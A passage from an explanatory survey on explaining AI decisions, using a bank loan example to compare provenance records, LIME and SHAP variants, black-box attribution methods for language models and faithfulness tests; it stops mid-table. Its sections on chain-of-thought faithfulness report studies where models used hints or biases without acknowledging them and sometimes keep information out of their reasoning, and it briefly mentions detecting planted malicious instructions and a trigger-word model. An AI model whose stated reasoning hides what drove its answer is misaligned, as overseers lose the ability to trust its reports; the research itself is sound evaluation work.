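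The quality of the review can matter legally, because the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means. *A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design* (Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In Ben's case, an entry with the officer's name would therefore not be enough to show that the decision wasn't solely automated. The bank would also need evidence of how much the officer relied on the 0.4.

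### Planning explanations before building the system

A bank that adds explanations to a finished system may find that it never logged the facts they need. Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, recommend planning the explanations first. In the first of their method's three phases, legal and business experts list the explanations that the organisation must provide and write an example of each. Engineers then build software to produce them, and finally the people who will use the explanations judge whether they are suitable.

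The engineers decide what the system must log, write queries to find the facts for each explanation, turn the example sentences into templates, and load everything into a separate explanation service. The service is modular because the bank can change its parts without altering the lending system. For example, the bank can reuse one template for applicants and staff by replacing "your credit score" with "the borrower's credit score".

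Tsakalakis and colleagues developed the first phase with partners in finance and education. They classify explanations along nine dimensions, including timing, form and content, so that engineers receive precise specifications instead of general legal principles. A "legal engineer", who works with both the compliance team and the engineers, translates the principles into specifications. The explanations are written from templates instead of by generative AI, because its output is imprecise, but this means the service can answer only the questions that somebody anticipated.

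Huynh and colleagues estimated how long the engineering took in two simulated cases. For credit card applications, producing 34 sentences took 29.6 person-days, or about 6.5 hours per sentence, which includes part of the time spent building the explanation service. For school places, the service already existed, and 12 sentences took 3.2 person-days, or two hours each.

They call two hours an upper bound because the engineers had no graphical tools, but this seems optimistic, since the engineers had helped devise the method. The figure also excludes drawing up the requirements and connecting the service to a real organisation's systems, and it is estimated from the dates of file changes and each engineer's share of working time. Despite planning ahead, the engineers had to revise their work 13 times, sometimes because the record lacked a fact that an explanation needed.

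Twelve people from a credit agency and a school admissions team gave feedback, most of it very positive. This suggests the explanations would help staff, but it is weak evidence that applicants would understand them.

### Turning interpretability into a checklist

A requirement that a model be interpretable is hard to test because there is no agreed way to measure interpretability. In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) replace it with requirements a tester can check, for example, that the developers saved the training data, the test data and the steps they used to prepare the data.

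Their first experiment used a linear regression with one input. They repeated the recorded steps in a spreadsheet (removing empty entries, rescaling the input and fitting a line) and got the same formula as the original program, so the record was complete enough to rebuild the model. But a formula with one input is easy to understand without knowing its history, so the experiment doesn't show that records make a complex model easier to interpret.

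The second experiment used a classifier that predicts whether somebody has a high income from inputs such as age, education and weekly working hours. The researchers couldn't reproduce its behaviour by hand, so they saved counterfactual explanations in a file to map where its predictions change. A tester can confirm that the file contains the counterfactuals, but this test doesn't detect misleading ones.

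Vonderhaar and colleagues also found no existing tool that could correctly record all the information they needed. The one they chose stored the data preparation steps as model parameters, so anyone searching the record for those steps would have to know to look under the parameters.

### Records that cross company boundaries

Ben's record stops at the credit report because the bank can't log what happened inside the bureau. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, proposed recording the flow of data through whole chains of companies. The record would cover the inputs to each decision, the companies involved and the decision's consequences.

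An investigator could trace the record back from Ben's refusal to the company that introduced a mistake. If the bureau discovered that one of its sources was faulty, it could trace the record forward to all the lenders that had received the bad data, and they could reconsider their decisions. The record could also carry conditions on how data may be used. For example, if Ben had allowed the bureau to share his history only for credit checks, a program could stop the bank from using it for advertising.

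Singh and colleagues describe two ways to capture the data. With disclosed provenance, programmers decide what each application should log, which keeps the record short and relevant but misses anything they didn't anticipate. With observed provenance, the operating system or cloud platform logs the data flows between all the programs running on it. This is less likely to miss something, but the logs can become enormous, and somebody still has to enter what an officer was thinking by hand. Singh and colleagues therefore expect that most systems will need both.

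The paper is a proposal and describes several problems that would have to be solved first. The companies need a shared format, a way to join records they store separately, and reasons to trust one another's records. A bureau that could be liable for Ben's refusal has an incentive to leave out the entry that proves its mistake, although an honest record could also clear it of blame. Secure logging can make it harder to change an entry later, but it can't guarantee that the entry was true when it was written.

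Records can also be wrong without anyone lying, because staff may not follow the procedure their organisation describes. Ben's record might cite a policy requiring officers to phone applicants before refusing them, even if officer 7 stopped making those calls months ago. The difference matters in law because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that people can ask for the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data.

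More detail makes a record easier to check but riskier to share. Singh and colleagues warn that provenance data may be sensitive and may create new legal duties for whoever holds it. Ben's record contains his financial details and identifies a member of staff. A competitor could also learn from it which data the bank buys and when it sends a case to an officer. The records that Vonderhaar and colleagues recommend can include the model's weights and source code, and publishing those would mean the model was no longer a black box. The bank could keep the full record for auditors and give Ben only the sentences generated from it.

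### Combining records with feature attribution

A feature attribution and a process record can each reveal mistakes that the other would not. Ben scored 0.5 lower than Ana, and his Shapley values attribute the whole difference to income. They would do so even if the bank had copied his income incorrectly, because the model would have used the wrong figure. The record would let Ben check that figure. But it lists his income, debt and history as equally "used", so on its own it gives him no reason to check his income first.

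The record also shows which step needs explaining. In the example where the officer overruled the model, a feature attribution could correctly explain why the model recommended approval, but the applicant would want to know why the officer refused. Querying the model would not reveal that the officer made the final decision.

Feature attributions depend on good records. If the bank retrains its model after refusing Ben, querying the new version might explain a score he never received, so the bank has to keep the old version and his exact inputs. If it also logs the baseline, LIME's neighbourhood width and the random seed, an auditor can repeat the explanation and see how much it changes when those settings change.

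The online demonstrator already combines a record with a simple model query. It gives applicants answers from the record, and also lets them change their home ownership status and rerun the application to see whether the decision changes.

### Keeping LIME's altered inputs possible

Knowledge of the decision process can also improve the feature attribution itself. *Model-informed LIME Extension for Business Process Explainability* (Amit, Fournier and colleagues, 2022) uses a diagram of a lending process to stop LIME from creating impossible applications. In its example, loans of $1,000 or more go through a credit check and smaller loans go through a risk assessment, so every application has either a credit score or a risk score, but never both. The result determines whether a skilled or a novice agent handles the application.

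LIME needs outputs for thousands of altered applications, which is impractical when the process involves people and takes time. Amit and colleagues therefore trained a decision tree on 800 invented applications to stand in for the process, and used LIME to explain the tree's predictions for another 200. Standard LIME alters each column separately, and every altered application it produced broke the rule that an application has only one score.

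Their extension edits the altered copies of the application before LIME fits its formula. If the original has no risk score, for example, the extension removes the risk score from every copy. It then corrects other entries that contradict the diagram, such as the type of agent, and discards any copies that still break a rule.

The extended version and standard LIME disagreed about the most important input in 49 of the 200 cases. For each of the 49, two of the researchers independently wrote down which input they expected to matter most. They agreed with each other in 47 cases, and their choice matched the extended version in 36 of those and standard LIME in the other 11.

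This is modest evidence, since the data were artificial and the raters had helped to develop the method. The ratings also measure whether the explanations matched what experts expected, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. In 46 of the 49 disagreements, standard LIME ranked the type of agent first, while the extended version chose the credit or risk score. Skilled agents rejected 95 per cent of applications and novices only 1 per cent, so the type of agent was relevant. If the decision tree relied on it, standard LIME may have described the tree correctly. The extended version is better suited to explaining the process, in which an applicant can't get a different type of agent without a different score.

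The extension also depends on the accuracy of the diagram. According to a note in the example, novice agents should accept credit scores 10 per cent below the usual threshold during holidays. Amit and colleagues left this rule out because the data didn't record whether a decision was made during a holiday. If a real bank had such a rule, the altered applications would follow its diagram but could still misrepresent how it made decisions during holidays.

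## How are large models explained when only an API is available?

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a large language model that takes each application, with a covering letter and bank statements, and writes a recommendation. The bank rents the model from an AI company through an API, an interface that lets the bank's software send text to the model and receive text back, but gives the bank no other access to it.

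LIME and KernelSHAP need adapting to explain a large language model through an API. They fit a formula to numbers, but the model returns a paragraph. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so sending Ben's application twice can produce two different recommendations. An application can run to thousands of words, each of which could have its own switch. The company also charges for every query, so an explanation based on 5,000 altered copies is expensive.

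### Turning a written answer into a number

An explainer that alters the prompt has to measure how much the answer changed, which is easiest if the service returns probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. The bank can delete a sentence from Ben's application and calculate how probable the original recommendation still is. The model doesn't write a new answer for this calculation, so randomness in its choice of words doesn't affect the result.

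Many services return only text, so Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, tried several measures that compare the new answer with the original. One turns both answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculates how similar the lists are. Another uses a separate model to judge whether one answer follows logically from the other.

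The choice of measure can change the explanation. "We recommend approving the loan" and "We recommend refusing the loan" differ by one word, so a measure of general similarity may give them a high score, while a measure of logical consistency should give them a low one because they contradict each other. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some text-only measures produced explanations very similar to those based on probabilities, although this depended on the model and the task.

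### Explaining long prompts with fewer queries

MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, saves queries by scoring whole sentences of the prompt first. It then splits only the most important sentences into phrases or words and scores again.

Suppose Ben's application has 40 sentences of 20 words each, and the bank makes ten altered copies for every piece it scores. Scoring all 800 words separately would take 8,000 queries, while scoring the sentences takes 400. Splitting the three highest-scoring sentences into words leaves 37 sentences and 60 words, which take another 970 queries, for a total of 1,370. However, a sentence containing two important words with opposite effects could get a low score and never be split.

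MExGen can use a modified version of either LIME or Shapley values. Its version of LIME changes only a few pieces of the prompt at a time, so the altered prompts stay close to the original. Its version of Shapley values, L-SHAP, tests each piece only in combination with its neighbours. If Ben mentions an unpaid debt on the first page and again on the last, removing either mention alone may not change the output, and L-SHAP would never remove both together.

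Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on summarizing articles and answering questions about a passage, using three models with 306 million to 20 billion parameters. Compared with two rival methods that were allowed at least as many model calls, MExGen more often gave the highest scores to the parts of the input that most affected the output. These models are small by current standards, so the results don't show how well MExGen works on the largest ones.

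*ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes a free IBM toolkit that contains MExGen and two other methods. One of these, Token Highlighter, needs gradients, so it can't work through an ordinary API. The other, CELL, provides the equivalent of a counterfactual explanation. It searches for a small change to the prompt that would change the answer in a chosen way, such as making it contradict the original answer. In Ben's case, it might find that replacing "part-time" with "full-time" turns the refusal into an approval. This search can take many queries, so CELL has a version for long prompts that stays within a fixed number of queries. *CELL your Model* (2024) reports experiments on 500 prompts about moral questions and 500 news articles, measuring both the number of model calls and the size of each edit.

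A service that returns probabilities allows much cheaper explanations. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, explain a statement in an answer by finding the sentences in the prompt's background material that led to it:

1. ContextCite makes copies of the material, keeping or deleting each sentence at random with equal probability.
2. For each copy, it calculates the probability that the model would write the original statement.
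3. It converts the probabilities to log-odds, which suit a linear formula better.
4. It fits a linear formula with Lasso, the form of regression that LIME also uses, and reports one coefficient per sentence.

In one example, 32 copies were enough to explain a statement based on 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 measurements, but Lasso can often find the important ones if most of the others are zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depended on only a few sentences.

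ContextCite was tested with two small models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 copies, it matched or beat four alternatives, including gradients and removing one sentence at a time. When malicious instructions were hidden in the material, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential sentence more than 95 per cent of the time.

A sentence can lead a model to make a statement that the sentence doesn't support. If the model misreads "I have never missed a payment" and writes that Ben missed one, a search for supporting evidence would find nothing, but ContextCite should identify the misread sentence.

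ContextCite and MExGen's version of LIME also measure slightly different things. ContextCite deletes about half of the sentences in each copy of the application, so its coefficients describe a sentence's average effect across heavily cut versions. This resembles the equal-weight fit for Ana's loan. MExGen's version of LIME describes effects in prompts much closer to the real one. Their results can differ whenever sentences affect the answer jointly.

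### Separating a word's effect from chance

When the bank can see only text, randomness is harder to avoid. If the model would refuse Ben seven times out of ten, a single altered application that it approves is weak evidence that the alteration mattered. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, address this with Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), which compares many answers to each version of a prompt:

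1. It replaces one word with a close synonym.
2. It collects a set of answers to the original prompt and another to the altered one. The example code uses 40 of each.
3. It turns every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. It takes twice the average distance between answers from different sets, then subtracts the average distance within each set.
5. It shuffles the answers into two new sets several hundred times and counts how often the result is at least as large.

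If answers differ by 0.10 on average both within and between the sets, step 4 gives 0.20 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0, and the new word had no visible effect. If answers from different sets instead differ by 0.25, step 4 gives 0.50 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.30. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give 0.30 or more, so a low p-value means chance is an unlikely explanation.

DBSA does this for every word, so a 50-word note with three synonyms per word would require 150 altered versions and 6,040 answers, even if the bank collected the answers to the original only once. Rauba and colleagues also average the p-values for a word's synonyms, which can hide an effect. If one synonym has a p-value of 0.01 and two others have 0.5, the average is about 0.34, above the usual threshold of 0.05. In their medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words reached that threshold. They take this as a sign that the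 model was stable, but the test could also have missed a real effect.

When DBSA replaces words with synonyms, it can miss information that a model relies on. Replacing "unemployed" with "jobless" barely changes the meaning, so a model that relied heavily on Ben's employment might give the same answers to both. DBSA is better suited to finding dependence on details that shouldn't matter, such as which of two synonyms is used or, in another example, a person's name.

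Rauba and colleagues also ranked the words in one medical prompt for seven models. The rankings for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had a correlation of only 0.14, and the highest correlation between any two models was 0.44. Since nobody knows the correct rankings, it is unclear how much of this disagreement is noise and how much reflects real differences between the models. The results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did become more stable with more samples.

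### Finding words that act together

One number per input can't show that "not" and "bad" make a sentence positive only when they appear together. Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible, because 1,000 inputs form 499,500 pairs and over 166 million groups of three.

*SPEX* (2025) describes a method that can find such interactions among more than 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It hides different groups of inputs and records how the output changes. It identifies the important interactions using techniques from channel coding, the study of how to recover a message from a garbled transmission. The method can fail if many interactions matter, and it may still need too many queries when each one is slow or expensive.

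A successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), fits a set of decision trees to the outputs, then looks for interactions in the trees. It relies on interactions being hierarchical, meaning that when three words matter jointly, smaller groups of them usually matter too. According to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), ProxySPEX is about as faithful as SPEX with a tenth of the model calls. People still struggle to interpret complicated combinations of words. Researchers compared SPEX's results with facts that human annotators had marked as relevant, but the annotators listed the facts without grouping them, so agreement with the list can't confirm that SPEX found the right combinations.

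### Training an explainer in advance

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, query the model only to collect training data, so explaining a new answer requires no further queries. They use the collected prompts and answers to train a surrogate to tell real pairs from mismatched ones, such as a prompt with part of another prompt's answer. They then train a second network, the interpreter, which explains a chosen sentence in an answer by selecting the prompt sentences that best match it.

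The table compares the number of queries needed to explain one answer to a prompt of 15 sentences and 300 words.

| Method | What the service must return | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, smallest setting tested | Probabilities | 32 |
| MExGen's version of LIME, ten copies per sentence | Text | 150 |
| LIME, as Rezaee and colleagues ran it | Text | 1,000 |
| DBSA on every word, three synonyms each | Text | 36,040 |
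| Trained interpreter | Text | 20,000 in advance, then none |

Rezaee and colleagues calculate that the interpreter saves queries overall after 20 prompts, but they compare it with LIME at 1,000 queries per prompt. The threshold would be about 133 prompts compared with MExGen, which uses 150 queries per prompt, and 625 compared with ContextCite, which uses 32. A bank that explains every decision would soon pass all three thresholds, though it might have to retrain the interpreter whenever the AI company updated its model.

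The interpreter's explanations were cheaper than LIME's but less accurate. Rezaee and colleagues asked two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, to write short biographies from lists of facts. They scored each explanation by how much better the model reproduced a chosen sentence from the facts the explanation selected than from the remaining facts. With reproduction measured by logical consistency, the interpreter scored 0.108 for Llama and 0.228 for Gemma, while LIME scored 0.131 and 0.250. LIME's lead was much larger on the two other measures. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this to LIME's tendency to select facts that share exact wording with the answer.

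The interpreter also learns mainly from which sentences tend to accompany which answers. Its training can include querying the model with some sentences removed, but this step is optional. The finished interpreter doesn't check how removing a sentence would change the answer it is explaining. If the model usually refuses applicants who mention part-time work, the interpreter may cite Ben's part-time job even if the model refused him for another reason. Rezaee and colleagues accept that their method describes associations without establishing causes.

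### Describing an image classifier in words

An image classifier behind an API usually returns probabilities, and these can be enough to describe what the classifier has learned. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, search for words that describe each class, without using the classifier's weights or training images:

1. The search starts with a description such as "a picture of a random object".
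2. An image generator draws the description.
3. The classifier returns the probability that the image belongs to the class.
4. A program turns the change in probability into an instruction, such as to continue in the same direction with small adjustments.
5. A language model uses the instruction to suggest edits, and writes a new description for the next round.

UNBOX also takes words from the best descriptions, draws an image of each word on its own and keeps the five words that give the highest probabilities. For the class "dog sled", these might include huskies and snow as well as sleds. Unlike the other methods in this section, UNBOX gives a global explanation.

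Each class can take up to 1,000 rounds, or just over four hours at about 15 seconds per round on two high-end processors. The search stops early if the classifier recognizes the class in ten images in a row.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on 30 classes, using two classifiers with very different designs. They measured how close the five words were in meaning to the real name of the class. Random words scored 0.03, while UNBOX scored 0.64 for one classifier and 0.49 for the other. CLIPDissect, which needs both the weights and a set of images, scored 0.77 and 0.27. In a separate test of how well the words matched real photographs, UNBOX scored 0.56 and 0.43, while WWW, which also had access to weights and images, scored 0.66 and 0.63.

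Closeness to the class name is an imperfect measure of a good explanation. If a classifier recognized dog sleds only by the snow, "snow" would be the correct description but would score badly. The bias test is more informative because it used bird photographs in which the background often indicates the type of bird. UNBOX found "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds, which matches the known bias. However, these words came from another model's descriptions of the generated images, so they could partly reflect what the image generator usually draws around a bird.

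Carnemolla and colleagues then used the words to sort the training photographs into groups and retrain the classifier, which reached 88.6 per cent accuracy on the group it handled worst. This step requires the training photographs and permission to retrain the model, so a customer with only an API could discover the bias but would have to ask the owner to fix it.

### Asking the model to explain itself

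The quickest way to explain why Ben was refused is to ask the language model why it recommended refusing him, which takes one query. But the model writes this explanation after making the recommendation, so the explanation can't have influenced that decision. The model may be constructing a likely reason from Ben's application, as another reader could.

One way to check this is to test whether a model explains its own answers better than other models do. Rezaee and colleagues made this comparison possible in their biography experiment by also asking several language models to score each fact's importance. The table shows the gap for each explainer, again measured by logical consistency.

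| Explainer | Llama's biographies | Gemma's biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.066 | 0.143 |
| Gemma | 0.083 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| LIME | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

Llama explained its own biographies slightly worse than Gemma explained them, and only about half as well as Gemini. This suggests that Llama had no special insight into its own behaviour. Gemma's explanations of its own biographies were the best in the table, better than LIME's. But when Rezaee and colleagues measured similarity of meaning instead of logical consistency, Gemma's gap for its own biographies fell to −0.065. The models' explanations were usually far better than a random selection, but there is only weak evidence that either model had information about itself that other models lacked.

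Self-explanations also depend on the prompt. In *LEX-EC*, Harbison and Goel (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge students' personalities from their introductions on a course forum. For judgements of extraversion, they compared a prompt that asked for reasons with one that asked for reasons based on language and style. The second prompt shifted the stated reasons towards language and style, although the model still sometimes cited what students had written about. One person classified all the explanations, and the comparison covered one trait and one model. Still, the result suggests that a bank could get more income-related reasons in its letters by rewording its prompt to ask for them.

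### Testing written reasoning with hints

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is more likely to describe how the model reached its answer, because the model takes it as input when it writes the answer. But the text could still leave out something that affected the answer. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, note that it remains unclear how faithful such reasoning is.

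Researchers can test for omissions by adding a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They check how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

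If the model changes its answer on 40 questions and mentions the hint on ten of them, it acknowledges the hint in 25 per cent of those cases. Some answers would have changed even without the hint, so a careful tester has to estimate how many and adjust for them.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to show the problem clearly. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A, or suggested a wrong answer in the prompt. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task. The models often wrote convincing arguments for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 such explanations the researchers read mentioned the bias.

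Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked them to, whereas developers train newer reasoning models to do so at length. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, tested two of these newer models with six kinds of hint. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

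### Testing written reasoning by changing the question

Hints are artificial, so a low score doesn't show how often reasoning misleads in ordinary use. Counterfactual tests change something in the question and check whether the reasoning accounts for any change in the answer. The bank could change Ben's postcode and run the model on both versions. If the recommendation changed but the reasoning mentioned only his income both times, the reasoning would have left out a factor that affected the recommendation.

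*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. A model that consistently answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them, and its reasoning may include invented facts to support each answer. The paper found this pattern in 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

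Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore did very well on the reversed-question test, although it failed to acknowledge most of the hints it used in the hint test. The two figures don't conflict, because the hint test counts only cases in which the hint changed the answer, while the reversed-question test checks all pairs for one type of contradiction. A percentage for how faithful a model's reasoning is would mean little without a description of the test.

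### Useful evidence, but an incomplete record

The strongest argument for reading a model's reasoning is that some tasks are too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps. A hint such as a remark that the answer is C takes no working out, so a model can use it without writing anything about it. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. These hints helped only if the model worked something out first, and the model's reasoning then nearly always showed that it was using the hint.

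This suggests that reasoning is more informative about long calculations than about simple influences. If the language model has to add up Ben's monthly outgoings from three bank statements, its reasoning will probably show the sum, and an employee could find a mistake in it. A preference for applicants from the north requires no calculation and could affect the recommendation without appearing in the reasoning, yet this is the kind of influence that an applicant or a regulator would most want to find. Researchers have also found that models can sometimes keep information out of their reasoning when they have an incentive.

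A factor's presence in the reasoning is therefore better evidence than its absence. If the model writes that Ben's postcode counts against him, the bank has good reason to investigate, but it can't conclude that the postcode had no effect just because the model doesn't mention it. The bank may not have the full reasoning either, because some companies show customers only a summary or nothing at all.

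The model's stated reasons can still reduce the number of queries the other methods need. Testing every word of a 300-word application with DBSA would take about 36,000 queries, but if the model gives Ben's income as the reason for refusing him, the bank can test that claim alone. It could change the income figure and collect 40 recommendations each for the original and changed applications, which takes 80 queries. If the model starts to approve the loan, his income did matter. If it still refuses him, either the stated reason was false or something else would have led to the same result. The bank would also have to choose and test factors that the model didn't mention, such as his postcode.

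## How can one tell whether an explanation is faithful?

The bank can check a single stated reason, such as Ben's income, by changing that input and querying the model again. Checking a whole explanation is harder, partly because people want different things from it. They may want it to reproduce the model's outputs for similar inputs, to identify what the output depends on, or to let them predict the model's output for a new input.

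An explanation can match a model's past decisions, and even predict many new ones, without naming anything the model uses. Suppose a bank's formula approves applicants with good incomes, and all such applicants so far have lived in the north and all the others in the south. The rule "lend to northerners" would match every past decision, although the formula uses income and not location. The rule would also predict new decisions well until a southerner with a good income applied.

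### Agreement with nearby outputs

A direct test is to alter the input and compare the actual change in the output with the change that the explanation implies. For LIME, R² does this on LIME's own altered copies. For any list of attributions, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a measure called infidelity:

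infidelity = average of [ φ · I − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

Here I is the alteration to the input, φ · I is the fall in the model's output that the attributions predict, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall. A lower score is better. When the alteration switches inputs off, φ · I is the sum of those inputs' attributions.

The table tests two explanations of Ana's score: her Shapley values, and the effects of removing each input on its own.

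| Switched off | Actual fall | Shapley values predict | Individual effects predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Debt | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| History | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Income and debt | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Income and history | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Debt and history | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| All three | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Whoever chooses how the test alters the inputs can determine which explanation scores better. If the test switches off one input at a time, the individual effects have an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values 0.0067. If it weights all seven rows equally, the Shapley values have the lower infidelity, at 0.0057 compared with 0.0114 for the individual effects.

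Other checks are easier to pass. Faithfulness correlation measures whether larger attributions go with larger changes in the output, so doubling every attribution doesn't change the result. *NObSP* (2026) uses it alongside other measures, on the grounds that no single measure is neutral between families of methods. Another check tests whether the attributions add up to the right total, but Sarpong and Commey point out that some methods always pass because their design guarantees the total. An explanation that attributed the whole 0.7 to Ana's credit history would also pass.

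### Removing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest

Deletion tests check whether the output depends on the inputs that an explanation names. For text, comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's score after deleting the named words, and sufficiency is the fall after deleting all the other words. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, because the named words alone should keep the model's score up.

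Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can give opposite results for the same explanation. For example, an explanation might name only income for a loan applicant who has a good income and good savings. If the bank lends to anyone who has either, the applicant still gets the loan without the income, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst result. The applicant also gets the loan with the income alone, so sufficiency is 0, the best result. If the bank requires both, it refuses the loan when either is removed, so comprehensiveness gives its best result and sufficiency its worst. Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the other two.

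For images, researchers usually remove pixels gradually. The deletion test replaces pixels with a filler, such as black, starting with the highest-ranked. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly. The insertion test starts with an image made entirely of filler and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, which should make the score rise quickly.

The choice of filler affects the result. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test for over 15 explanation methods on more than 2,000 images, using the image classifier ResNet50. The ranking of the methods changed when they changed the filler.

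The same thing happens with a model that only adds up weighted inputs. Suppose the first input has a value of 10 and a weight of 1, and the second has a value of 2 and a weight of 3. Setting each to zero in turn changes the score by 10 and 6, so the first seems more important. Adding the same amount of noise to each changes the score in proportion to its weight, so the second seems three times as important. A test that uses zeros therefore favours methods that multiply weight by value, while a test that uses noise favours methods that report only the weight.

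### Altered inputs unlike any real data

When a deletion test removes part of an input, the model's score may fall because the model has lost information it was using, or because the altered input is unlike anything in its training data. Two image classifiers could agree on every real photograph but disagree on photographs that are half blacked out, and so receive different explanations for the same real photograph. LIME, SHAP and the deletion test all depend on the model's outputs for altered inputs, so the test can have the same weakness as the explanation it is checking.

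Picard and colleagues found that the insertion test gave much more stable rankings than the deletion test when they changed the filler. However, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data, so a method could do well mainly by restoring a realistic image quickly. In the deletion test, 80 per cent of the score came from images that were still fairly realistic.

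None of the usual fillers that Picard and colleagues tried both removed the information and kept the image realistic. For most of them, the classifier confidently recognized some object in an image made only of filler. Picard and colleagues designed a filler that achieved a better balance, but generating it requires the classifier's internal features, which an outsider cannot access.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts attributions as faithful only if they predict the effects of a stated set of alterations and those alterations are realistic, meaning that the model encountered alterations of that kind during training. Deleting words would therefore be a fair test of a model trained on texts with missing words. Customers who use a model through an API usually cannot find out whether it was trained on such texts.

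### Retraining without the top inputs

A test called ROAR, short for Remove and Retrain, tries to avoid strange inputs by training a new model on the altered data:

1. Researchers average the attributions over the training records to rank the inputs.
2. They replace the highest-ranked inputs with their average values in every record.
3. They train a new model on the altered records.
4. They measure how much less accurate it is than the original.

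ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained model, but the explanation describes the original one. If savings carry the same information as income, a model retrained without income can use savings instead. Its accuracy would barely fall, even if the original model had relied entirely on income. ROAR also tests an average ranking, so it can't show whether Ben's own explanation is right. It also requires the training data, which outsiders seldom have.

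*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) applied ROAR to five attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, and found almost no difference between them. Accuracy, averaged over removals of up to half of the inputs, was 78.8 to 80.1 per cent on census data and 74.9 to 76.7 per cent on credit-card data, compared with 81.5 and 77.4 per cent for the original models. Removing the inputs lowered accuracy so little that the test could hardly have separated good rankings from mediocre ones.

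### Models with planted rules

Researchers can check an explanation against a known answer if they generate the data from a rule they chose. Katakam generated data with 20 inputs, of which only five or six affected the correct label, and trained neural networks on it. The table shows how well each method's ranking of the inputs matched the rule (1 is a perfect match) and how much of the total attribution went to irrelevant inputs.

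| Planted rule | LIME's match | SHAP's match | LIME, irrelevant inputs | SHAP, irrelevant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 0.70 | 0.64 | 17% | 16% |
| Mostly curves | 0.36 | 0.51 | 62% | 41% |
| Mostly products of two inputs | 0.23 | 0.47 | 63% | 50% |

In the last row, 14 of the 20 inputs were irrelevant, so spreading the credit evenly would have given them 70 per cent. LIME did only slightly better.

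These figures may make the methods look worse than they are. The planted rule determined the labels, but the networks had to learn it from noisy examples, and on the two harder tasks they were right on about 85 per cent of new examples. A network might have used some irrelevant inputs, and an explanation that named them would then be correct. Katakam also defined the right answer using the slope of the planted rule at each input. The paper's new method uses slopes too, and it had the best match on all three tasks. The comparison used a version of SHAP designed for neural networks, not KernelSHAP.

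In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) build small networks by hand, so that each network computes exactly the planted rule. This approach can also find programming mistakes. DeepLIFT gave poor results on one task when run from a popular software library, and the error disappeared when Lee and colleagues corrected the library's implementation.

They also trained a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. A correct explanation should give the trigger word all the credit. The table shows the share of credit the trigger word received in two versions of the model, one of which responded to the trigger more reliably.

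| Method | More reliable version | Less reliable version |
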